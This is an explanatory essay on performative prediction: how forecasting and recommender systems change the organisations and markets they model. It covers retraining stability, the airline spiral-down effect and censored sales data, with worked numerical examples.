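# When AI recommenders reshape organisations to fit their own models: how it happens, how to detect it, and when it is an alignment failure

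## What it means for a recommender to reshape what it models

Many organisations act on the output of software that forecasts demand, ranks applicants, sets prices or advises staff, and doing so can change the organisation itself. Suppose a bakery has a steady counter trade and also takes irregular orders, such as wedding cakes or breakfasts for a visiting film crew. It buys a staff-scheduling tool whose forecast rests on the assumption that demand stays much the same from week to week. The tool recommends enough people for the counter and no spare staff. When a large order comes in, there is no one to fill it, and after a few bad weekends the manager stops accepting such orders. A year later, the sales records are smoother and the forecast error has fallen, although nobody has improved the tool. The bakery may be better or worse off, depending on whether the irregular orders made or lost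 money.

The scheduling tool is a *recommender*, a term used broadly here for any system whose forecast, ranking, score or advice people or other software act on, from a news feed to a coding assistant. *Performativity* is the influence of a prediction or recommendation on the thing it is about. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for utterances, such as "I apologise", that do something instead of reporting something. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) brings the concept into machine learning, where most theory had assumed that a model does not affect the source of its data.

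A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's output changes the data on which it is later run, judged or retrained. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) gives the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a score to prioritise cases. The score affects which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and therefore which cases turn out to be viable. Those outcomes then go into the next model. Performativity does not need a loop, since an election forecast that a newspaper publishes once may sway voters even if no one feeds the result back into a model.

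*Drift toward the model* is narrower than either. It means a change in an organisation, caused by a recommender, that makes the recommender's assumptions truer or its inputs easier to read. The term applies whether or not the change is good.

### Predictions that come true and predictions that undo themselves

When depositors trust a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can break a sound bank. The sociologist Robert K. Merton analysed this case in 1948 as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A route recommendation can instead make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The navigation system shows a small country road as the fastest way home, many drivers take it, and it jams. Because none of the drivers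 is gaming the system, Kehrenberg and colleagues do not treat performativity as a new name for Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A published forecast can come true despite reactions of this kind, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had overstated the problem in 1928 when he argued that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, then at least one forecast y* satisfies y* = R(y*) and comes true after publication. This is because the graph of R runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

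Take the country road, and suppose the share of its capacity in use turns out to be 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.1 attracts enough drivers to produce 0.74. A forecast of 0.5 produces exactly 0.5. The bank is more troubling, because the theorem promises one such forecast and does not rule out several. If depositors expect one in twenty of them to withdraw, perhaps about that many do and the bank stands; if they expect nine in ten, nine in ten run. Either forecast would have been accurate, so its accuracy is no evidence that the outcome was coming anyway. (The same gap returns in machine learning, where a model can be the best fit to the data its own use produces without being the best model to deploy.)

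Accuracy doesn't measure benefit either. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. When the help works, the prediction turns out false, as the district intended. A prediction can also push an outcome in the predicted direction but past what was predicted. If a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, the higher interest makes default more likely, so the model ends up underestimating the risk it helped to create.

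### Models that change markets

Sociologists of finance have developed the most useful scale for describing how much a model influences the world. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) starts with the weakest case, generic performativity, in which practitioners merely use a model. In effective performativity, using the model makes a difference to what happens. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world more like the model. The opposite can also occur. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reserves that term for cases where using a model undermines the model's own postulates, which is a more serious problem than the everyday failure of markets to match a theory.

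The use of a model is, on its own, little evidence that the model has changed anything. MacKenzie cites the suggestion that the US auctions of communications spectrum, in which game theory played a celebrated part, would have ended much the same without it. De Unánue and Sobrino hold that deployed machine-learning systems show at least effective performativity. That may be true of most of them, but a reviewer cannot assume it of any particular system, because staff ignore many scores.

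The Black-Scholes formula is the standard example of a model that made the world resemble it. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973 to value call options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. The formula calculates the option's value from the share's current price, the set price, the time left, the risk-free interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how widely its price swings.

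The Black-Scholes option-pricing formula fitted market prices poorly at first. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that Black and Scholes found only an approximate match with prices in New York, and that prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, initially differed from the formula even more. By the second half of the 1970s the gaps had become economically insignificant, partly because Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used the sheets to find options that were expensive relative to others on the same share, sold those, and bought the cheap ones as a hedge, which pulled prices toward the formula.

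Market conditions also moved closer to the assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula, which are that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow any part of a share's price at the riskless rate, and that selling borrowed shares carries no penalty. These assumptions were wildly unrealistic in 1973 but became much less so, partly because of cheaper technology and free-market politics. In one case, the formula itself helped loosen a restriction on borrowing. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit, but option market makers won permission to hedge entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the ratio that the Black-Scholes analysis prescribed. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and because traders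 used it, rather than because it had discovered existing price patterns.

*Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) offers a serious rival account. Mixon compared modern option prices with quotations from the 1870s, a century before the formula, and found the same seven regularities in both. The biggest change was in the level of implied volatility. For a share with an annual volatility of 30 per cent, the volatility implied by option prices fell from an estimated 54 per cent in the nineteenth century to 36 per cent on a modern exchange. This fall appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes it mainly to the exchange and only partly to the formula. Mixon and MacKenzie are partly measuring different things. Mixon looks at how expensive options were overall, while MacKenzie's strongest price evidence concerns whether options on the same share were priced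 consistently with one another. Still, the price history is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The price sheets and the Regulation T exemption are better evidence because they show people using the formula to alter the market.

MacKenzie notes that a model built into procedures and software can have its effects even when the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it. The same holds in organisations; nobody at the bakery has to believe that demand is steady. He also denies that just any formula could have made itself true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published double the correct value, those who relied on it would have lost money and others would have traded against them. Even the correct formula did not keep the market in line with it permanently, and MacKenzie writes of its Barnesian phase as past. This check on wrong models is much weaker inside an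 organisation, because no one profits by betting against a scheduling tool and the customers the bakery turned away do not appear in its sales records.

### Making things easier to read

Option markets came to fit a model's assumptions. An organisation can also move toward a model by becoming simpler to observe. The classic study of that process, James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is about governments. It describes how officials who could not follow local customs imposed surnames, standard measures and land registers so that they could tax, conscript and police. Scott calls the quality they wanted *legibility*. The resulting records were selective, but they had state power behind them, and much of the reality they described was remade to match.

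His central example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765. To survey a sample plot, assistants walked side by side carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size held and compiled tables that officials could use to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The tables covered only saleable wood and left out everything else, including the fodder, thatch, kindling and medicines that villagers took from the same trees.

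Then the foresters changed the forest. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted trees of one age in straight rows, often only Norway spruce, until the woods looked like the tables. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, but problems appeared with the second. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce, apparently because the first planting had drawn on soil built up by the old mixed forest. He offers the story as a parable. It shows that the harm from simplification can take decades to appear, but not how often such harm occurs.

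People on the spot often knew what the tables omitted. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practice, and points to the work-to-rule strike as proof that organisations depend on it. In such a strike, employees can almost halt production by following every written rule to the letter.

Scott does not oppose all simplification, and says that public health and welfare depend on it. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver calling for help is better served by the state's name for the road, Route 77. The essay also describes how simplification can do harm. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, as a proxy for size, and peasants responded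 by building with as few openings as possible, which damaged their health for more than a century. Levy (2010) stresses that planners reshape society to make it more knowable, and often succeed, which corrects the reading sometimes given to Scott that planners fail because they know too little.

Like the forester's tables, present-day software records some things and leaves out others. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) defines something as legible to a system if the system can perceive, represent or process it. A music-streaming service records how many clicks a listener makes before settling on a song, but not whether the listener is working or entertaining friends. Something is *model-legible* if it is arranged so that a given model can read, classify or predict it easily. The term is always relative to a model. The scheduling tool may be unable to interpret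 the bakery's order book, even if the book is perfectly clear to the woman who has kept it for ten years.

### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone checking a deployed system needs to keep three questions apart:

1. Did the system cause the change?
2. Did the change make the system's assumptions truer, or its inputs easier to read?
3. Did the change serve the organisation's aims?

If the answer to the first two questions is yes, the organisation has drifted toward the model, whatever the answer to the third. The bakery might have dropped its irregular orders because the film studio closed. Its records would then look just as smooth, but the tool would not have caused the change. MacKenzie makes the same point about markets in general: a shift toward a model after people adopt it is consistent with the model having caused the shift, but does not prove it. The school district's warnings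 cause a welcome change that makes the predictions less accurate. The Prussian forest did drift toward the model, and whether that was good depends on whom one asks and when. Villagers lost their grazing and firewood at the start, while the treasury did well for most of a century.

De Unánue and Sobrino, who see performativity as more an institutional matter than a technical one, propose a usable way to answer the question about aims. They compare a system's effects with what the organisation did before, however untidy that was, and let the people with a stake in the outcome say which effects they want. But drift can make this comparison impossible. Once nobody at the bakery remembers what its irregular orders earned, they have only the smoother records to go on.

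Drift can arise in at least four ways. When a model is retrained, the new version may learn from records that the previous version's advice helped to create. Even without retraining, people may arrange their work around a false assumption until the records seem to confirm it. A system trained for low error or predictable responses may score better by making people more predictable than by learning more about them. People may also adapt on purpose, rewriting a CV or redesigning a product line because they know, or think they know, what the system can read.

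## Calculating where repeated retraining leads

When a company keeps retraining a model on records that earlier versions helped to produce, the versions may settle, oscillate or diverge. If they settle, the resulting model may still be a poor one to use. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, gives the mathematics for working out which of these will happen. A later survey by two of the four has the same title.

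### The framework

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed source of data with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, meaning its penalty for error on a single record z, then its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ).

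The parameters appear twice in this formula, because a change to the model alters both the predictions and the records that test them. Retraining deals with only one of the two. Whoever retrains a model holds the latest records fixed and looks for the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. An analyst can test for stability by refitting the model on records from one deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to confirm, because the analyst has to compare the model with every alternative, judging each on the data it would have produced.

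### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same mathematics can describe a firm that scores its new recruits. Half of the recruits have experience in the trade (x = +1) and half do not (x = −1). The model predicts that a recruit's chance of passing the first-year review is 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared error. Managers give better assignments to recruits with high scores, so the score affects who passes. The actual chance is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, where μ is the difference that experience makes by itself and ε is the strength of the score's influence.

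Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The first model has θ = 0 and predicts 50 per cent for everyone, but 60 per cent of experienced recruits pass and 40 per cent of the others, so the best fit to the first year's records is θ = 0.1. Once managers act on the new scores, the pass rate of experienced recruits rises to 63 per cent, and the next fit is 0.13. The one after that is 0.139. Each value is μ plus ε times the last, so the sequence settles where θ = μ + εθ, which is at θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143.

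Finding the optimal model takes a little more algebra. Squared error has two parts. One is the randomness of the outcome, which equals p(1 − p) when the true pass rate is p and is greatest at even odds. The other is the square of the gap between the predicted rate and the true one. With m short for μ + εθ, the two parts are 1/4 − m² and (m − θ)², and their sum is

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

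This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25.

| θ | Predicted pass rate, experienced recruits | Actual pass rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first model) | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 0.13 | 63% | 63.9% | 0.231 |
| 0.143 (stable) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model is the less well calibrated of the last two. It predicts that 75 per cent of experienced recruits will pass when 67.5 per cent do, which adds about 0.006 to its squared error. But the exaggerated scores also push the pass rates further from 50 per cent, which reduces the error due to randomness in the outcomes by about 0.010. The model's total squared error is therefore lower. The recruits do not benefit overall, since half of them pass, as before, and the pass rate of those without experience has dropped from 40 per cent to 32.5 per cent.

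Nobody can refute a stable model with the data it generates. The firm's records will show the predicted pass rate of 64.3 per cent year after year, but they won't show that the rate would be 60 per cent if managers ignored the scores. An optimal model, by contrast, may make distorted predictions because they make the outcomes easier to predict. This is a form of *steering*, which means lowering error by changing the people or processes predicted rather than by learning about them. Ordinary retraining does not optimise for such gains. If the firm deployed the optimal model and then retrained it, the next two versions would be 0.175 and 0.1525, moving back towards 0.143. Even so, retraining has raised the pass rate from 60 per cent to 64.3, part of the way to the rate the optimal model would produce.

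The optimal model can also understate the true rate. If ε were −0.3, so that high scores made recruits complacent, it would predict 56.3 per cent when the true rate was 58.1 per cent.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper gives three conditions under which retraining is certain to converge. The first is that the distribution map D is *ε-sensitive*, which means that a change in the parameters moves the data by at most ε times the size of that change. The measure of how far the data moves is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each set of data is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the least work, in weight times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other.

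The other two conditions concern the loss. It must be *γ-strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. This ensures that there is a single best fit, which does not change abruptly when the data shift slightly. The loss must also be *β-smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. This limits how much a shift in the data can affect the fit.

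Now let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data of model θ. Under these conditions, for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than 1 and each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Exactly one stable model therefore exists, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. In the recruitment example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3 and the distance to the stable model shrinks from 0.143 to 0.043 to 0.013.

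The factor also determines how quickly retraining converges. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that convergence slows as the factor nears 1. At 0.3, four rounds remove 99 per cent of the initial distance to the equilibrium. At 0.9 it takes 44 rounds, which is eleven years for a firm that retrains quarterly. If a reviewer sees the parameters barely move from one version to the next, the system may have settled or may still be far from equilibrium.

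Perdomo and colleagues show with small counterexamples that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does:

- Without strong convexity, it can swing for ever however weak the influence. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ, then retraining from any start except zero leaps from one end of the range to the other and back.
- Without smoothness, a loss with a sharp kink can produce the same kind of swing.
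- If the influence is too strong, the models can run away. Let the outcome be 1 + εθ and the loss the squared error. With ε = 1.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger values, even though a stable model exists at −2. With ε = 1 there is no stable model at all.
- If the data jump instead of shifting gradually, there may again be nothing to settle on. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever θ is at least 1/2 and is 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

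Jumps matter because many organisations act on a score only when it crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the score below which students get extra help. The data as a whole may still change gradually, because when there are many students with well-spread scores, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff. A jump in the data as a whole is more likely where many cases have nearly the same score, or where one cutoff determines one large decision, such as whether to keep a product line.

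The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates them may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features, including their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a variant that makes one small correction per round instead of refitting the model. It also settled for small values of ε, although none of those values met the condition they had proved for it.

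### What happens when the influence is strong

For several years the theory had few results for systems that strongly influence their data, which are the systems that most need review. Two results from 2026 go further. The first concerns *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions that developers usually add to stop a model from fitting noise. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that each outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which the model does not affect, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. The recruitment example has this form, with μx as the signal. Hardt proves that retraining with a large enough penalty converges to predictions proportional to the signal, however strong the model's influence is. The predictions may be the wrong size, but they rank items correctly. If a click depends 90 per cent on where a platform displays an item and 10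 per cent on the item's quality, repeated retraining with this penalty eventually ranks items by quality.

This encouraging result depends on the model influencing all items equally. Hardt's formulas also cover unequal influence, which can make the ranking wrong. Without the penalty, an item whose signal is s and whose outcome responds to the prediction with strength ε has a stable prediction of s/(1 − ε). If one product has a signal of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9, and another has 0.2 and 0.5, their stable predictions are 1.0 and 0.4. The product with half the merit ranks first because its sales respond more to promotion.

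Hardt's proof also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, however rarely. The bakery that stopped taking irregular orders does not meet this requirement, because retraining cannot recover a signal from orders that nobody records.

The second result uses a random mixture of models instead of a single stable model. When ε is well above γ/β, a single stable model can be hard to find even if one exists. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the search belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. They show that a mixture avoids this difficulty. The organisation keeps its successive versions of the model and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the versions together produced.

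This holds however people respond to the predictions, if the training method has *no regret*, which means that in the long run its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Under strong convexity, refitting to all past records, not only the latest, has no regret. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, this method produces versions that approach 1/2, which in that case is also the optimum. An organisation that deploys only its newest version doesn't get this guarantee.

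Common training methods lead to a stable mixture regardless of how the organisation reacts, so a reviewer who finds one learns very little about whether the reaction was good.

### Stable models that are bad to deploy

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the recruitment example, θ is limited to values between 0 and 1, so the bound of 0.6 covers more than half of the possible range and is not much use. The actual gap is 0.107.

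Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the gap can be as large as possible, with an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. They compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and cannot tell whether the same ideas would hold up elsewhere. In a version of the example with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better and negative values are allowed. The performative risk is then −0.25θ².

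The organisation starts with a model at θ = 1, where the loss is −0.25. The resulting records have z = 0.75, and on those records a model with θ = 0.75 would have had a loss of −0.281, so the organisation deploys it as an apparent improvement. The data then shift to z = 0.5625 and the actual loss is −0.141, which is worse than before. Each further round of retraining also worsens the loss, and the sequence converges to θ = 0, the worst model available. Here ε is 0.75, below the convergence threshold γ/β of 1, so all the conditions of the theorem hold. In this family of examples, retraining begins to raise the loss once ε exceeds half the threshold.

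An organisation could detect this pattern from figures it probably already has. Each new version does better than the old one in tests on past records, but worse in use than the old one did. One such result could have many causes, but a run of them should prompt a check for performativity.

Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which retraining leads to the same forecast however strongly the forecast affects outcomes. The forecast θ leaves the average outcome at μ but makes outcomes more variable, with a standard deviation of εθ. The best fit under squared error depends only on the average, so retraining does not account for this added variability, and the stable forecast is μ for any ε. The optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²). If average demand is 100 units and ε is 0.5, the stable forecast is 100 and the optimal forecast is 80, which lowers the performative risk by a fifth. If ε rises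 to 1, the optimal forecast drops to 50, but the stable forecast is still 100.

In another of their examples, every model is stable. The outcome is random with an average of θx, which is exactly what the model predicts, so the organisation's records will confirm whichever model it deploys. The spread of the outcomes grows with θ, so the model with the lowest performative risk is θ = 0. If the outcome were a shop's sales and the forecast decided how much stock it received, this model would forecast no sales, and the shop would sell nothing. An organisation that escaped the echo chamber by minimising performative risk could end up worse off, unless the loss measured something it cared about besides predictive error.

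Miller and colleagues point out that adding such a term has no effect on a system that merely retrains. A bank might penalise a model for a high average default rate as well as for predicting defaults badly. But the records already exist when the model is retrained, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and cannot change which one is chosen. The penalty matters only if the developers estimate how each candidate would change the data. Miller and colleagues propose deploying randomly varied models to learn these effects, then using the estimate to calculate the best model. In their version of the bank simulation, this method was clearly more accurate than the retraining methods, even when the model's influence on the data was weak.

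### What a practitioner can estimate

A model's builder knows its loss function, so finding γ and β is mostly a matter of calculation. Finding ε is harder, because records from a single deployed model are not enough to estimate it. If the recruitment firm has only ever used θ = 0.143, its pass rate of 64.3 per cent fits μ = 0.1 with ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.143 with no influence (ε = 0) equally well. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage: when every prediction comes from one model, the effect of a person's features cannot be separated from the effect of the prediction.

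Two successive retrainings can separate them. Hardt shows that in the linear case the ratio of the second change in the model to the first equals the strength of the influence. For the recruitment firm the first three models are 0, 0.1 and 0.13, so

ε = (0.13 − 0.1)/(0.1 − 0) = 0.3.

The firm can then calculate in advance that retraining will settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or 0.143. If the firm added a regularisation penalty, it would have to correct the ratio for that.

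Real records give a less exact answer. With 10,000 recruits in each round, chance alone gives the estimate of ε a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to tell a strong influence from none. A check using the following round would be nearly useless at this sample size, because the next change is only 0.009, with a random error of about 0.007.

Changes that the system did not cause are a more serious problem. The models 0, 0.1 and 0.13 would also appear if scores had no influence and experience had become more valuable between the two rounds, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.13. Hardt notes that when the environment changes over time, the ratio no longer isolates the influence of the scores unless the analyst can limit how the environment changes. To separate the two causes, the analyst needs either to vary the recommendations deliberately or to compare the results with places that the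 system does not reach.

The theorem's ε is the largest response to any possible change of model, and comparing two versions measures only one response. Even a clean estimate can therefore show that the influence is too strong for the guarantee, but not that it is weak enough. Measuring the response per point of score instead of per unit of θ also makes sense, because employees see scores and rarely see parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the theory built on outputs in this way.

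### What the theory leaves out

Most of the evidence for these results comes from proofs and simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues, whose survey covers the field up to early 2026, know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers usually take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. Such experiments can show that a method works if people follow that rule, but not how strongly a scheduling tool or a CV screener affects a real organisation.

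The basic framework also assumes that people have finished adapting to each model before the next retraining. Drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. Slow adaptation makes the two-round estimate misleading. If only a tenth of the managers in the recruitment firm change their habits after each release, the models are 0, 0.1 and 0.103, and the ratio gives an influence of 0.03, a tenth of the true value. The model is still moving towards 0.143 and needs more than 60 rounds to get close, but the firm would conclude that it had practically settled at 0.103.

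Researchers have extended the framework to such cases by letting the next set of data depend on the current set as well as on the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that retraining still converges if both kinds of dependence are weak enough. The extension covers delay, but its convergence results apply only if the data would end up the same wherever they began, provided the organisation kept one model in place for long enough.

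Many organisational changes persist after the model that caused them is replaced, whereas the basic framework assumes that restoring an old model also restores the old data. If the bakery went back to its old scheduling method, it would have spare staff again, but the film crews might have found another caterer and the baker who knew how to make wedding cakes might have left. Two bakeries could use the same tool for years and remain different because one lost those customers before the tool was corrected. A reviewer who wants to know whether retraining has caused such a loss needs records from before the tool arrived, because the sequence of later models cannot be used to estimate what going back would require.

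## Finding false assumptions that come to look true

Retraining adjusts a model's parameters but not its built-in assumptions. A model is *misspecified* if its assumptions are false of the system it describes, whatever its parameter values. More data may not expose the mistake, because an organisation that acts on the model may collect only data that fit it. Researchers have studied this most closely in airline ticketing, where a false assumption about customers can reduce revenue flight after flight while the forecasts become more accurate.

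### How airlines decide which seats to hold back

An airline that sells the same kind of seat at two fares must decide when to stop selling at the lower fare. It flies with empty seats if it stops too early, and if it stops too late, people who would have paid the higher fare find the plane full. The number of seats it holds back for the higher fare is the *protection level*.

The classic method for choosing it, Littlewood's rule, dates from 1972. Let f₁ be the higher fare and f₂ the lower one. Selling a seat cheaply now brings in f₂ for certain. Holding it back brings in f₁, but only if enough customers for dear tickets turn up. It therefore pays to hold back one more seat for as long as f₁, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat, is greater than f₂. The best protection level y is the point where the two are equal, which is where

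P(demand for dear tickets ≤ y) = 1 − f₂/f₁.

With fares of $400 and $200, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the airline protects enough seats to meet the median demand for $400 tickets. If the lower fare were $300, it would protect only enough for the 25th percentile, which demand exceeds three times in four.

The rule works well if each customer wants only one kind of ticket and those who want cheap ones book first. It goes wrong when some customers would pay $400 but buy at $200 if they can. Demand for expensive tickets then depends on how many cheap ones the airline offers, so it has no fixed value.

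### The spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that uses the rule anyway and keeps updating its estimate of demand from past sales. Customers who would have paid more buy cheap seats instead, so the airline sells fewer expensive tickets. It takes this as a sign of weak demand for them, reserves fewer seats for them on the next flight, and so offers more cheap ones.

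For example, a plane might have 100 seats and 110 customers who arrive in random order. Of these customers, 77 would pay $400 but prefer to pay $200, and the other 33 will pay only $200. The airline begins by protecting 77 seats for the $400 fare, one for each customer who would pay it. The first 23 customers all buy $200 tickets, although about 16 of them would have paid $400. That leaves 87 customers, of whom about 61 buy $400 tickets. The airline concludes that demand for $400 tickets is 61 and protects 61 seats next time.

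If the airline protects y seats, the first 100 − y customers buy cheap tickets and 10 + y customers remain. Since 70 per cent of those will pay $400, the airline sells 0.7 × (10 + y), or 7 + 0.7y, $400 tickets. This holds for y above 23.3. Below that, the protected seats sell out before everyone willing to pay $400 has bought one.

| Flight | Seats protected | Dear tickets sold | Forecast error | Revenue |
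|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 60.9 | 16.1 | $28,960 |
| 2 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 11.3 | $27,670 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 41.7 | 7.9 | $26,770 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 36.2 | 5.5 | $26,140 |
| Eventually | 23.3 | 23.3 | 0 | $24,670 |

If the airline sold no cheap tickets, 77 people would pay $400 and it would earn $30,800, a quarter more than it ends up with. Yet the usual indicators all improve. The forecast error falls to zero, the number of empty seats falls from 16 to none, and nobody willing to pay $400 is turned away.

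The final level is performatively stable, since the airline's own sales now produce the same estimate every time, but the assumption behind it is still false. If the airline withdrew its cheap tickets tomorrow, 77 people would again pay $400, so a short change of policy would expose the mistake. A short change might not expose the bakery's mistake, because demand there actually became steady.

### When the spiral goes down, up or nowhere

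The airline makes this mistake even when its records are complete. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that restates the main results of Cooper and colleagues, gives an example in which the airline records every customer, including any it turns away. The plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers would each pay 400 but will pay 100 if they can. The airline starts with the best possible protection level, reserving all 60 seats for the 400 fare. For each later flight, it sets the level at the 75th percentile of all the demand for 400 tickets it has recorded so far. The level falls to 50 on the second flight, 40 on the fifth, 30 on the seventeenth and 20 on the sixty-fifth. By flight 257, revenue per flight has dropped from 20,000 to 5,000.

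Each step down lasts about four times as long as the one before, because the percentile moves only once three quarters of the whole history lies at the lower values. Revenue does not change between flights 65 and 256. If the flight ran daily, a manager who compared one month with the next would see no decline for the half year before the last drop.

The same false assumption can also be harmless. If exactly 60 of these customers competed for the 60 seats, any starting level up to 60 would confirm itself. With 70 customers, the level would climb until the airline sold no cheap tickets, which is the best policy. A reviewer who finds the false assumption therefore can't tell from that alone how the level will change.

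The fares can also determine which way the protection level drifts. In a case Eijken sets out, recorded demand for higher-fare tickets is normally distributed and averages exactly the current protection level. If the lower fare is more than half the higher one, Littlewood's rule sets the next protection level below that average. The next flight's sales then centre on the new level, and the rule lowers it again. The adjustments shrink in proportion to 1/k on flight k, but their sum has no limit. If the lower fare is less than half the higher one, the level drifts upward in the same way. Cooper and colleagues considered normal demand unrealistic but studied it because so many earlier models had used it.

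Updating a wrong model can be worse than leaving it alone. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat flight for which the best protection level (the number of seats held back for the higher fare) was 95. The airline's model, which left out customers who would buy either ticket, gave a level of 70. When the airline adjusted the level after each flight, the level fell towards zero in all ten runs shown, so that every seat sold at the lower fare, even though about 50 people per flight wanted only the higher-fare ticket and arrived last.

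These results come from models and simulations and do not measure what any real airline lost. The evidence that the assumption was in use and was false is better. MIT lecture slides list among the foundations of traditional systems the assumption that demand for each fare class is independent and passengers buy only the product they prefer. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* (Cao, Kleywegt and Wang) reports that airline customers choose the cheapest available fare disproportionately often. The assumption was more reasonable when different fares carried different restrictions. *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments* (Dar, 2006) connects the spiral with the simpler fares that many airlines had adopted, which made tickets easier to substitute for one another.

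### When sales stand in for demand

Shops face a similar problem, but it comes from missing records. If a shop stocks 100 loaves and 120 people want one, the till records 100 sales. Statisticians call such data *censored*, because true demand lies somewhere above recorded sales.

Suppose daily demand is 80, 100 or 120 loaves with equal probability, and the shop stocks its average daily sales from the previous period. If it starts with 100 loaves a day, it sells 80, 100 or 100, which averages 93.3. The next averages are 88.9 and 85.9, and the stock eventually settles at 80. The shop then sells exactly 80 loaves every day, as forecast, and loses a fifth of its potential sales.

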